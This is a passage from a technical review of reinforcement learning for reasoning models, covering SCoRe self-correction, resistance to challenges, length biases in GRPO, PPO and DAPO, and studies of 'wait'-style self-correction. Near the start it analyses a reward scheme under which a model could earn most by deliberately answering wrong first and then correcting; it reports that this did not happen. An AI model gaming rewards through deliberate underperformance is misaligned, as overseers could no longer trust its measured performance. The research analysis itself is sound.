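| Wrong, right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |

The bonus makes the total reward for correcting a wrong answer four points higher than the total for spoiling a right one. Without it, the two totals are equal. If training maximized this total, the highest reward would go to a model that deliberately got the first attempt wrong and then corrected it. That did not happen in the experiment, where first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%. The second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the first under the full method, compared with 2.2 points without the first training stage and 2.6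 without the bonus.

The untrained model lost 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, while the model trained with SCoRe gained 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Of that difference, 14.4 points came from making fewer correct answers wrong and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. In maths, the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. Part of what it had to overcome was the prompt, which suggested an error whether or not there was one. On programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved mostly by correcting more wrong answers. The share of problems it corrected rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share it changed from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

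### After SCoRe

SCoRe is now mainly of historical interest, because reasoning-trained models revise their work within a single chain of thought, without a second turn or a bonus for improvement. Tsui found little or no blind spot in them. But this kind of training does not necessarily teach a model to defend a right answer. When Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, retrained SCoRe as a baseline and challenged it with counterarguments from other models, it gave up right answers about as often as the untrained model did. Three other versions trained with verifiable rewards also answered better on their own but were no better at withstanding a challenge.

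The two untrained models in these tests, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, gave in too easily. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B finished with the right answer 53% of the time and Gemma-2 9B 25% of the time. When the model was wrong and the challenger right, the figures were 84% and 93%. A developer who saw only the second pair of figures might think the models were good at accepting correction.

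In Abbasloo and Cheng's remedy, the model answers a question, makes the strongest case it can against that answer without seeing the answer key, judges whether the objection's answer is correct, and answers again. An automatic check scores both answers and the judgment. The reward subtracts 0.5 points for abandoning a right answer and 0.5 for rejecting a correct objection. Against eleven strong challengers not used in training, the share of right answers given up was 25 percentage points lower for Qwen and 36 lower for Gemma than in versions with ordinary training. First answers were no less accurate. The method needs questions with checkable answers, and many disputes between users and chat models have no such answer.

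## Why do chains of thought grow during reinforcement learning?

Chains of thought can grow because longer reasoning solves more problems and so earns more reward. They can also grow because of how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates. The usual form of GRPO divides each answer's update by its length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Removing that division reduces the growth but doesn't stop it. In many runs length falls instead, especially when the starting model writes more than the problems require or often hits a token limit.

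### The growth of R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model, with no imitation stage. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer received reward for a correct final result and for putting the reasoning between the right markers. During training, the average length of the model's outputs on the training questions rose steadily, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

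The limit on output length clearly affected the growth, which DeepSeek presents as something the model learned without outside intervention. The limit was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps and 65,536 after that. Length and accuracy both jumped when it changed. An output that reaches the limit before stating an answer normally earns no reward, so the limit in effect penalizes long reasoning. Doubling it removed that penalty for outputs between the two limits. The jump in accuracy suggests that at least some of the extra reasoning was useful.

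Chains of thought can grow because longer ones earn more reward. If a short chain of thought solves a hard problem 40% of the time and a long one 70%, a check on the final answer will reward the long one more often, and any sound algorithm will make it more common. Alternatively, the loss function itself may lengthen outputs, even when the extra tokens don't increase the reward. Early in training, both explanations predict the growth that DeepSeek observed. To distinguish them, researchers need to keep the reward function fixed and change the algorithm, or give every answer the same reward.

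### How GRPO treats long answers

For each question $x$, GRPO samples $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. In its usual form it maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\Big], \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

$$m_{i,t} = \min\Big(\hat A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\;\hat A_i\,\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\Big)$$

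where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $m_{i,t}$ is the contribution of its $t$-th token, and $\hat A_i$ is the answer's advantage, here also divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and the clipping limits how far one round of updates can move it. At the first update every ratio is 1. Leaving out the factor $1/G$, the push on each token is then simply $\hat A_i / |y_i|$.

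If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, dividing the advantage by length gives each token of the short answer a push of −0.01 and each token of the long one a push of −0.001. Training therefore discourages the long answer only a tenth as strongly at each token. If both answers are right and have an advantage of +1, the pushes are +0.01 and +0.001, so the division favours the short answer.

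Suppose two answers begin with the same 99 tokens. One then stops, while the other continues with "Wait" and 900 more tokens. If both are wrong, the token that ends the short answer gets −0.01 and "Wait" gets −0.001, so the model becomes more likely to continue at this point. If both are right, it becomes more likely to stop. Without the division by answer length, the two tokens would get the same penalty or reward, and neither choice would be favored over the other.

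*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) described this bias and argued that it could explain part of the growth that others had interpreted as improved reasoning. It is uncertain how much of the growth it explains. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so if two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, for totals of +3.46 and −3.46. The bias towards short right answers therefore partly offsets the bias towards long wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) treats the net effect on GRPO as minor for this reason.

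It is also unclear whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* compares the probabilities of whole answers and doesn't divide by length, but code can differ from the published formula. The PPO formula doesn't divide by length either, yet Liu, Chen and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. Other groups had used some of these implementations to reproduce R1-Zero's growth in length. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that the division comes from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

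### Removing the division

Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), replaces $1/|y_i|$ with a constant, such as one over the token limit. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves. The standard deviation is 0.24 if one of 16 answers is right and 0.5 if eight are, so dividing by it roughly doubles the relative weight of the harder question.

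Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, outputs grew longer under both as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, outputs kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five maths tests, wrong answers were substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. The team saw a similar difference with a Llama model that had received extra pretraining on maths. Under GRPO, that model's outputs became longer as its accuracy rose, which could have been mistaken for another case of a model learning to reason at length.

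Outputs also grew without the division, so the loss function cannot account for all of the growth. The part that continued after the reward had levelled off is the most likely to be an artefact, especially since it was concentrated in wrong answers. The correction, Dr. GRPO, reduces bias but makes updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

### Growth when no answer earns more than another

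In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) tested whether outputs grow when length cannot improve the reward. They used PPO to train a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned the same reward of −0.5. The outputs still grew longer, and the loss fell as they grew.

Their explanation depends on how PPO uses its second network, the critic, to spread the final reward over the tokens. A token's advantage is the sum of later changes in the critic's estimate of how well the answer will turn out, each multiplied by a factor $\lambda$ for every token in between. If the estimate hardly changes until the end, the only large change is the final one, $\Delta$, the reward minus the critic's last estimate. A token $k$ places before the end then has an advantage of about $\lambda^k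 \Delta$. With the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 places from the end receives only 0.6% of $\Delta$.

Added up over the whole answer, these advantages come to about $\Delta/(1-\lambda)$, or $20\Delta$, however long the answer is. Common PPO code then divides by the number of tokens $T$, which gives an average loss of roughly

$$L \approx -\frac{\Delta}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

For a wrong answer with $\Delta = -1$, the loss is 0.02 at 1,000 tokens and 0.002 at 10,000. For a right answer, the loss is negative, and it is lower when the answer is short. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long wrong answers and short right ones. With $\lambda = 1$, the main term no longer depends on length, but errors in the critic's estimates then add up over the whole answer and can make training unstable.

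The formula is weaker evidence than it seems, because it describes only the size of the loss. The optimiser can only adjust the probabilities of tokens in answers the policy has already written, so it cannot reduce the loss by making those answers longer. Longer wrong answers will have a lower average loss whatever made them longer. The growth itself is better evidence. Every answer earned −0.5, so the reward did not favour long outputs, and the growth must have come from the algorithm, errors in the critic or chance. One possible mechanism is that $\lambda$ concentrates the penalty on the last few dozen tokens of a wrong answer, including the one that ended it. Training would then discourage stopping much more than it discourages the earlier decisions to continue. The experiment covers one small model and four problems, so it shows that such growth can happen but does not measure how much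 it contributes to ordinary runs.

GRPO's length bias affects training only on questions that the model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. If the model never solves a problem, every advantage is zero and the bias has no effect. When Fatemi and colleagues trained on such problems, only the drift penalty still affected the policy, and the shortest outputs became much shorter.

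Fatemi and colleagues also dispute the account given by Liu, Chen and colleagues. They point out that a longer answer has a larger divisor but also more terms in the sum. They argue instead that when an answer is wrong, GRPO can lower its loss by making the ending token less likely, which encourages longer outputs. That is true, but the same update also makes every other token in the wrong answer less likely, including those that continued it. A full explanation has to weigh the effect on stopping against the effect on continuing.

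### Averaging over all tokens

DAPO, an algorithm that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, instead adds up the terms for all tokens in all the answers and divides once, by the total number of tokens. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, explains that DAPO does this because each token of a long answer has little influence under GRPO, which makes it harder for a model to learn from long, complex solutions.

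The three rules differ only in what they divide by. The table applies them to a group with equal numbers of 100-token and 1,000-token answers, for an advantage of 1 and again leaving out $1/G$:

| Algorithm | Divides each answer's sum by | Push per token: 100 tokens, 1,000 tokens | Total push: 100 tokens, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The answer's own length | 0.01, 0.001 | 1, 1 |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant, here 1,000 | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.1, 1 |
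| DAPO | The group's average length, 550 | 0.0018, 0.0018 | 0.18, 1.8 |

Dr. GRPO and DAPO give every token in a group equal weight, so longer answers have more influence on the update. This creates a new problem if right and wrong answers differ in length. Suppose four right answers have 500 tokens each and four wrong ones have 1,500. Under GRPO, the right answers contribute +4 to the update and the wrong ones −4. Under DAPO, they contribute +2 and −6, so the update mostly discourages wrong answers.

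Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this sign-length coupling, because the balance between positive and negative updates depends on length. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) had raised the same objection to DAPO. To correct it, Huang, Zeng and colleagues average over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weight each average by the number of answers in its set. This returns the totals in the example to +4 and −4, but a long right answer still counts for more than a short right one.

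They trained two Qwen models on two sets of maths problems and measured average accuracy on six tests of maths and coding. Each cell gives the highest accuracy during training, followed by the accuracy at the end:

| Model and training set | GRPO's averaging | DAPO's averaging | Balanced averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
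| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

Balanced averaging had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings, though by only 0.3 points in two of them. Of the two older rules, DAPO's averaging reached a higher peak accuracy than GRPO's with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose answers varied widely in length. But with Qwen3-1.7B, whose right and wrong answers differed more from each other in length, DAPO's had lower final accuracy than GRPO's on both training sets.

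Practical advice is also divided. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide from November, recommends GRPO's averaging over DAPO's, arguing that weighting every token equally rewards length regardless of correctness. That claim is too strong, because a long wrong answer also receives a larger total penalty.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, work out when DAPO's averaging should lengthen outputs. An answer of $|y_i|$ tokens contains $|y_i| - 1$ decisions to continue and one decision to stop. Adding the advantages for continuing and subtracting those for stopping gives a measure of the pressure towards longer outputs:

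$$\Phi = \sum_i \hat A_i\,(|y_i| - 2) = \sum_i \hat A_i\,|y_i| = G\,\sigma\,(L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{wrong}})$$

The 2 disappears because the advantages sum to zero. $L_{\text{right}}$ and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average lengths of the right and wrong answers to the question, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example above, $\Phi$ is 8 × 0.5 × (500 − 1,500) = −4,000, so the update favours shorter outputs. By this measure, training amplifies whatever relation between length and correctness already exists in the model's own answers.

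The measure is crude because it treats every token as a point where the answer could have stopped. It also assumes that each answer ends before the token limit. An answer cut off by the limit continues at every token, and its advantage is usually negative, so training on it pushes the model towards shorter outputs.

Even if outputs grow only when right answers are longer than wrong ones, they can grow in a model whose wrong answers are longer on average, because GRPO and DAPO compare only answers to the same question. Wrong answers are usually longer. On 500 competition maths problems, Fatemi and colleagues found that right answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 3,518 tokens and wrong ones 11,519. For Microsoft's Phi-4, which is not a reasoning-trained model, the averages were 529 and 1,107. But these averages pool different problems, and hard problems produce answers that are both longer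 and more often wrong. Among attempts at the same hard question, the long ones can still be the ones that succeed.

### Can an algorithm be both unbiased and neutral about length?

These papers use "bias" in two senses. Liu, Chen and colleagues mean that the expected update departs from the gradient of the average reward, the direction in which a small step raises the reward fastest. Huang, Zeng and colleagues mean that an answer's length changes how much it counts. In July 2026, Fei Ding, Yongkang Zhang and colleagues published a theorem that, with outcome rewards, no way of weighting answers by length can avoid both biases at once.

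Let $w(|y|)$ be the weight on each token of an answer $y$ that is $|y|$ tokens long. If the policy can shift probability freely among answers, the expected update matches the gradient for every possible reward only if $w$ is the same for all lengths. But for long and short answers to have the same total influence, $w(|y|) \times |y|$ must be the same for all lengths. Both conditions can hold only when all answers are equally long. Dr. GRPO satisfies the first condition and GRPO the second.

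The theorem has two important limits. It concerns outcome rewards, which give one score to a whole answer. Schwab (2026) points out in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* that the theorem also rests on realizability assumptions, which concern the output distributions the model can produce. A real language model uses the same parameters for every question and cannot adjust each answer's probability separately.

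Rewards for parts of an answer fall outside the theorem, but they don't remove the influence of length. In the method of Han and colleagues, a stronger model finds the first mistake in each wrong answer, and training penalises only the text from there on. By their measure, outputs then lengthen whenever

$$\frac{L_{\text{right}}}{L_{\text{wrong}}} > 1 - \bar s$$

where $\bar s$ is the average share of a wrong answer that comes before its first mistake. If mistakes come halfway through on average, right answers need only be more than half as long as wrong ones for outputs to grow. To keep growth in check, Han and colleagues treat an answer that reaches the token limit as wrong from its first token.

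A biased update can also still raise the reward, as long as it points roughly the right way. Schwab studied when dividing by length makes an update point the wrong way, so that a small step lowers the average reward. His main example has three possible outcomes and an average reward of 0.9. The last column gives the change in each outcome's probability, in percentage points, for an update of size 1:

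| Outcome | Probability | Steps | Push per step | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10% | 100 | −0.9 / 100 = −0.009 | +0.03 |
| Right, short | 10% | 1 | +0.1 / 1 = +0.1 | +0.14 |
| Right, long | 80% | 100 | +0.1 / 100 = +0.001 | −0.17 |

The short right answer gains so much probability that the long right answer becomes less likely, and part of the probability the long answer loses goes to the wrong answer. The model therefore succeeds slightly less often, even though training discouraged the wrong answer and encouraged both right ones.

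This reversal needs extreme differences in length. With these probabilities, the long outcomes must be at least 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also checked 1,176 other combinations of probabilities. None reversed when the long outcomes were up to ten times as long as the short one, and 13% did when they were 100 times as long. Lengths must also vary among the right answers or among the wrong ones, because the update points in exactly the right direction if all right answers have one length and all wrong answers another. Balanced averaging uses one weight for right answers and one for wrong ones, so its update also points in exactly the right direction with a single question and many samples.

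A temporary reversal may not matter in the end. In a small simulated task, Schwab compared updates with and without the division, starting from an average reward of 0.855. After 512 attempts, the reward had risen by 0.021 without the division and fallen by 0.004 with it. After 8,192 attempts, it had reached 0.955 without the division and 0.971 with it. The version with the division also finished ahead at half and at double the learning rate. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect a trade-off between two kinds of bias, but developers can't use it to predict which rule will give the better model.

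### What decides whether length rises or falls

Whether chains of thought grow depends a great deal on the starting model. Length can fall if a model already writes more than its problems need. In *Shorter but not Worse* (2025), more than 15% of outputs initially hit a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Average length then fell steadily while accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from roughly 33% to 70%. The paper attributes this to the team keeping easy problems, which a model can solve briefly, in the training set. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports a sharp early drop in length when reinforcement learning began from an instruction-tuned model that reads images. Accuracy improved, but the reasoning stayed short and trivial. When the team rewarded length directly, outputs grew substantially and accuracy hardly changed.

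Token limits also favor shorter outputs. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of outputs initially exceeded a limit of 3,072 tokens, and that share dropped quickly during training. *PAEC* acknowledges that the limit may select against long outputs. R1-Zero's limit was ten times as high at the start and twenty times as high after step 8,200. A run with a low limit is therefore weak evidence about whether longer reasoning would have helped.

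Additional rewards can affect the length of outputs even when they aren't based on length. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained models to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Outputs quickly became shorter when only the answer was rewarded, but stayed about as long as the base model's when the format was rewarded too. Both versions reached similar accuracy. With the format reward, nearly every output contained Python code, but the model didn't work through the code step by step to reach its answer, so the additional text seems to have contributed little.

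A learned score can favour answers for their length alone, as reward models do in preference training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a policy on a continuous score that favoured short answers, even when all the answers to a problem were right or all were wrong. It also tested corrections that removed this preference to varying degrees. With no correction, outputs became 35.2% shorter during training. With two intermediate corrections, length changed by −4.2% and +12.8%, and with the full correction it rose by 33.6%. The direction of the change matched the score's remaining dependence on length.

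When a task needs long outputs, GRPO's division by output length can keep them too short. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists every object in a crowded image. A good output that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Dividing by length gives each token of a short output more weight in the update. Early in training, the short outputs were also more likely to have a positive advantage, so the model learned to list fewer objects. The team used Dr. GRPO's constant divisor to avoid this.

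Liu, Yin and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of how algorithm and data affect length. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text, on ViRL39K, a set of science and social science questions. With only the loss function changed, outputs became longer with GRPO and shorter with a related algorithm, GSPO. Both algorithms divide by length, but GSPO clips whole answers instead of single tokens. With the usual clipping limits, GSPO discards more wrong answers than right ones, so most of the remaining update reinforces right answers. Among these, dividing by length favours short ones. When the team kept GSPO but added harder questions from competition maths to the training set, outputs grew.

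The team's own correction multiplies the GSPO loss for each answer by the answer's length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. Outputs then grew faster, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME was up to 2.9% higher than with GSPO for one text model and up to 6.9% higher for another. Preventing the algorithm from shortening outputs improved the answers in these runs, whereas the growth that Dr. GRPO removed had barely improved accuracy.

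## Does reinforcement learning teach models to correct themselves, or only to say "wait"?

Reinforcement learning can make self-correction more frequent, but base models already write "wait" and go back over their work before this training. It is less clear whether training makes the corrections more effective. Attempts that contain a correction are usually less accurate than attempts without one, partly because models correct themselves more on hard problems and after mistakes. When researchers insert an expression of doubt into a failed attempt, the model sometimes recovers, so the words can have an effect. But reasoning-trained models express most of their unprompted doubts when they are on the right track, and they often find a problem without fixing it.

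### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

While training R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers noticed an intermediate version interrupt its own solution to an equation with nested square roots. The model had squared both sides and was working through the result when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returned to the original equation and started again.

DeepSeek presented the passage as a sign that a model can learn to rethink its approach without being shown how. R1-Zero had no imitation stage, but training would have reinforced going back over its work if that led to more right answers. However, one example can't show how often such passages occur, whether they help, or whether the model could already write them before training.

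### Corrections in base models

Liu and colleagues, who also proposed Dr. GRPO, looked for these passages in several base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero. They gave the models 500 competition maths problems, and nearly all of them re-examined their work in some answers. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Other researchers had already found such passages in the base models behind open copies of R1-Zero, but had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base.

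Passages in which a model seems to correct itself are hard to count. "Increase k and check again" may describe a step in a search rather than a second thought. The words "wait" and "try again" caused so many false alarms that Liu and colleagues left them off their keyword list. They combined the keyword search with a check of the answers by GPT-4o-mini. They counted a question if any of eight answers to it contained self-reflection, so the results show that self-reflection occurs but are little guide to how common it is. Llama often wrote "think again", while Qwen2.5 tended to use phrases such as "double-check" and "re-evaluate". Liu and colleagues suspect these differences come from the pretraining data.

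R1-Zero re-examined its work more often than its base model did. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question that had prompted self-reflection, then compared the accuracy of answers with and without it. For nearly half the questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate. That count includes ties, such as easy questions the model always solves, so a modest benefit is still possible.

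A base model's habits also affect how much it gains from training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more, which they traced to four habits: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed some of these habits, but Llama rarely did. After Llama had imitated examples of them, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen. This worked even when the examples ended in wrong answers, so the habits mattered more than the solutions.

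The result makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already writes. Suppose a model backtracks in one attempt out of 1,000, and training samples 16 answers per question. Only about one question in 63 will then have any backtracking to reward. If the model backtracks in one attempt out of 10, about four questions in five will.

### A million attempts, few corrections

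In the largest study of these passages, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) trained three small models with GRPO and analysed more than a million chains of thought produced over the course of training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B separately on cryptic crossword clues, maths problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B only on maths. Every 50 training steps, each model attempted a fixed set of test problems eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its tokens.

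A chain of thought counted as a "reasoning shift" if it contained both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a material change to the earlier reasoning. Writing "wait" and then switching from completing the square to factoring would qualify, but writing "wait" and continuing as before would not. A program searched for cues, and GPT-4o then judged whether the reasoning had changed.

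Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all attempts. The table gives the results by task. Its last column estimates the difference in accuracy between attempts with and without a shift at the same problem, after adjusting for temperature:

| Model and task | Attempts with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Difference on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +3.3 points (not significant) |
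| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −5.3 points |

About 70% of shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved. In maths, only about 3% of attempts contained a shift. Shifts did not become more common or more helpful as training went on, so reinforcement learning did not teach these models to correct themselves more.

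The study also set a stricter test for an "aha moment", based on a problem $q$ and a checkpoint $k$, a saved version of the model from partway through training:

$$P_i(\text{correct}\mid q) < \delta_1 \;\text{ and }\; P_i(\text{shift}\mid q) < \delta_2 \quad \text{for every earlier checkpoint } i$$

$$P_k(\text{correct}\mid q, \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct}\mid q) > \delta_3$$

To pass, the model must previously have failed at the problem and rarely shifted on it, and must now do better when it shifts. With eight attempts and $\delta_1 = 1/8$, a single earlier success rules the problem out. In the maths and crossword tests of Qwen2.5-1.5B, fewer than 0.6% of problem-checkpoint pairs passed, even with the thresholds d'Aliberti and Ribeiro selected as most favourable.

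### Why attempts with corrections score lower

For Qwen2.5-1.5B on all three tasks together, accuracy was 2.57% on attempts with a shift and 16.44% on those without. This doesn't mean that shifts lowered accuracy, because about 83% of the attempts with a shift were at Rush Hour, where accuracy was near zero with or without one.

The same thing can happen within a single test, because hard problems provoke more corrections. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at easy problems and 1,000 at hard ones, and corrections help with both:

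| Problems | Attempts with a correction | Accuracy with a correction | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 95% | 90% |
| Hard | 200 | 20% | 10% |
| All | 220 | 27% | 54% |

Most corrections occur on hard problems, which makes corrections appear to halve accuracy. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes this effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, this comparison reduced the accuracy gap from 38 points to 8. The apparent benefit of shifts in crosswords also became too small to distinguish from chance.

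The gaps of 5 to 8 points that remain in maths could still be misleading, because mistakes provoke corrections too. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. It makes no mistake in 60 attempts, which all reach the right answer, and makes a mistake in the other 40. It writes a correction in 5 of the attempts without a mistake and 20 of those with one, and half of those 20 recover. Attempts with a correction are then right 60% of the time (15 of 25), compared with 73% for the rest (55 of 75), even though 10 of the right answers would have been wrong without a correction. To measure the effect of a correction, researchers have to compare attempts that were going equally well until the correction began.

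### Triggering a second look

One way to avoid the problem is to have the model reconsider every attempt, whether or not it would have done so on its own. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro queried their models a second time with the added words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose by 8.41 points. The other two maths models gave mixed results. The repair and spoilage rates below follow from the paper's counts of answers that changed:

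| Model | First accuracy | Accuracy with the cue | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B's second answers repaired 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. Chance doesn't explain this gain, because fresh attempts would on average have repaired as many answers as they spoiled. But the model was as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a wrong one, and it gained accuracy because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. With the same two rates, a model that started with more than half its answers right would have lost accuracy.

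The paper's introduction describes the 8.41-point gain as the result of reconsidering under high uncertainty, but the figure covers all 320,000 maths attempts. The measure of uncertainty was entropy, averaged over the tokens of the first attempt:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token, and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two. In a smaller test of Qwen2.5-1.5B with three other cues, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a right second answer by 2.2 to 2.5. This did not carry over to the larger models. The relation was not significant for Qwen2.5-7B, and for Llama higher entropy went with worse second answers.

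The models' own shifts did not help even when the models were uncertain. Among the fifth of Qwen2.5-1.5B's maths attempts with the highest entropy, those with a shift were 7.4 percentage points less accurate than those without one.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the doubt in the cue, because the experiment had no neutral second query, such as "Let's continue", to give the model another chance to work without suggesting an error.

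### The limits of small training runs

These results may not apply to models like R1. The three models had at most 8 billion parameters and trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Their maths answers were also limited to 750 tokens, while R1-Zero's limit was never below 32,768. A model that detects an error after 600 tokens has only 150 left to start again, so training under this limit does little to reward self-correction.

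The shifts were also not entirely spontaneous. The crossword instructions told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed, and the maths instructions told it to repeat its steps if it spotted an error. Some of the shifts may therefore have been attempts to follow these instructions.

The detection method could also miss corrections, because it required an explicit cue and would overlook a wrong value that a model replaced without comment. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro checked GPT-4o against six volunteers on only 20 chains of thought. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 18 of them, but pairs of volunteers agreed only 70% of the time, so people evidently find it hard to say what counts as a change of reasoning.

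The paper also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself, but the results are hard to interpret. R1's rate of shifts on maths is given as no more than 0.25% in the text but about 5% in an appendix table. R1 also solved only about half the MATH-500 problems in this test, although DeepSeek had reported 97.3% on the same set. Something in the setup, perhaps the length limit in the instructions, seems to have kept R1 from reasoning normally.

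### Rethinking and rechecking

Averages over all corrections can also hide the different uses of "wait", which a model may write while still looking for a solution or after it has found one. To tell these apart, *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cut chains of thought short at many points and measured the probability that the model would answer correctly from each point. In successful attempts, this probability often rose suddenly. The paper calls a "wait" before the largest rise a "rethink" and one after it a "recall", which usually comes as the model double-checks or summarises its solution.

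They compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned to reason by imitating about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B by imitating about 1,000. Before the rise, s1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" as the R1 model. But the R1 model's "waits" were about four times as likely to lead, within 384 tokens, to a gain of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. A small set of examples had taught s1.1 to write "wait", but it made less progress after writing it than the R1 model did.

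This comparison can't establish that rethinking caused the improvement, because a "wait" before the largest rise is by definition followed by a rise. The difference between the two models is more informative, because the same definition applied to both. However, both had learned by imitation, so the difference doesn't show what reinforcement learning would add.

"Wait" was also more common in failed attempts. At the start of a new paragraph, the R1 model gave it an average probability of 26% in wrong attempts and 15% in right ones. Hard problems could explain that gap, so Hwang and colleagues tried blocking five words associated with wrong attempts, including "wait", "but" and "alternatively". Average accuracy on three tests fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the R1 model and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B, for which they blocked a slightly different set. It rose from 70.2% to 71.2% for s1.1.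 A word can therefore be more common in wrong attempts and still help a model correct itself. The test doesn't isolate the effect of "wait", though, since blocking "but" or "if" also disrupts ordinary reasoning.

### Doubt that a model can act on

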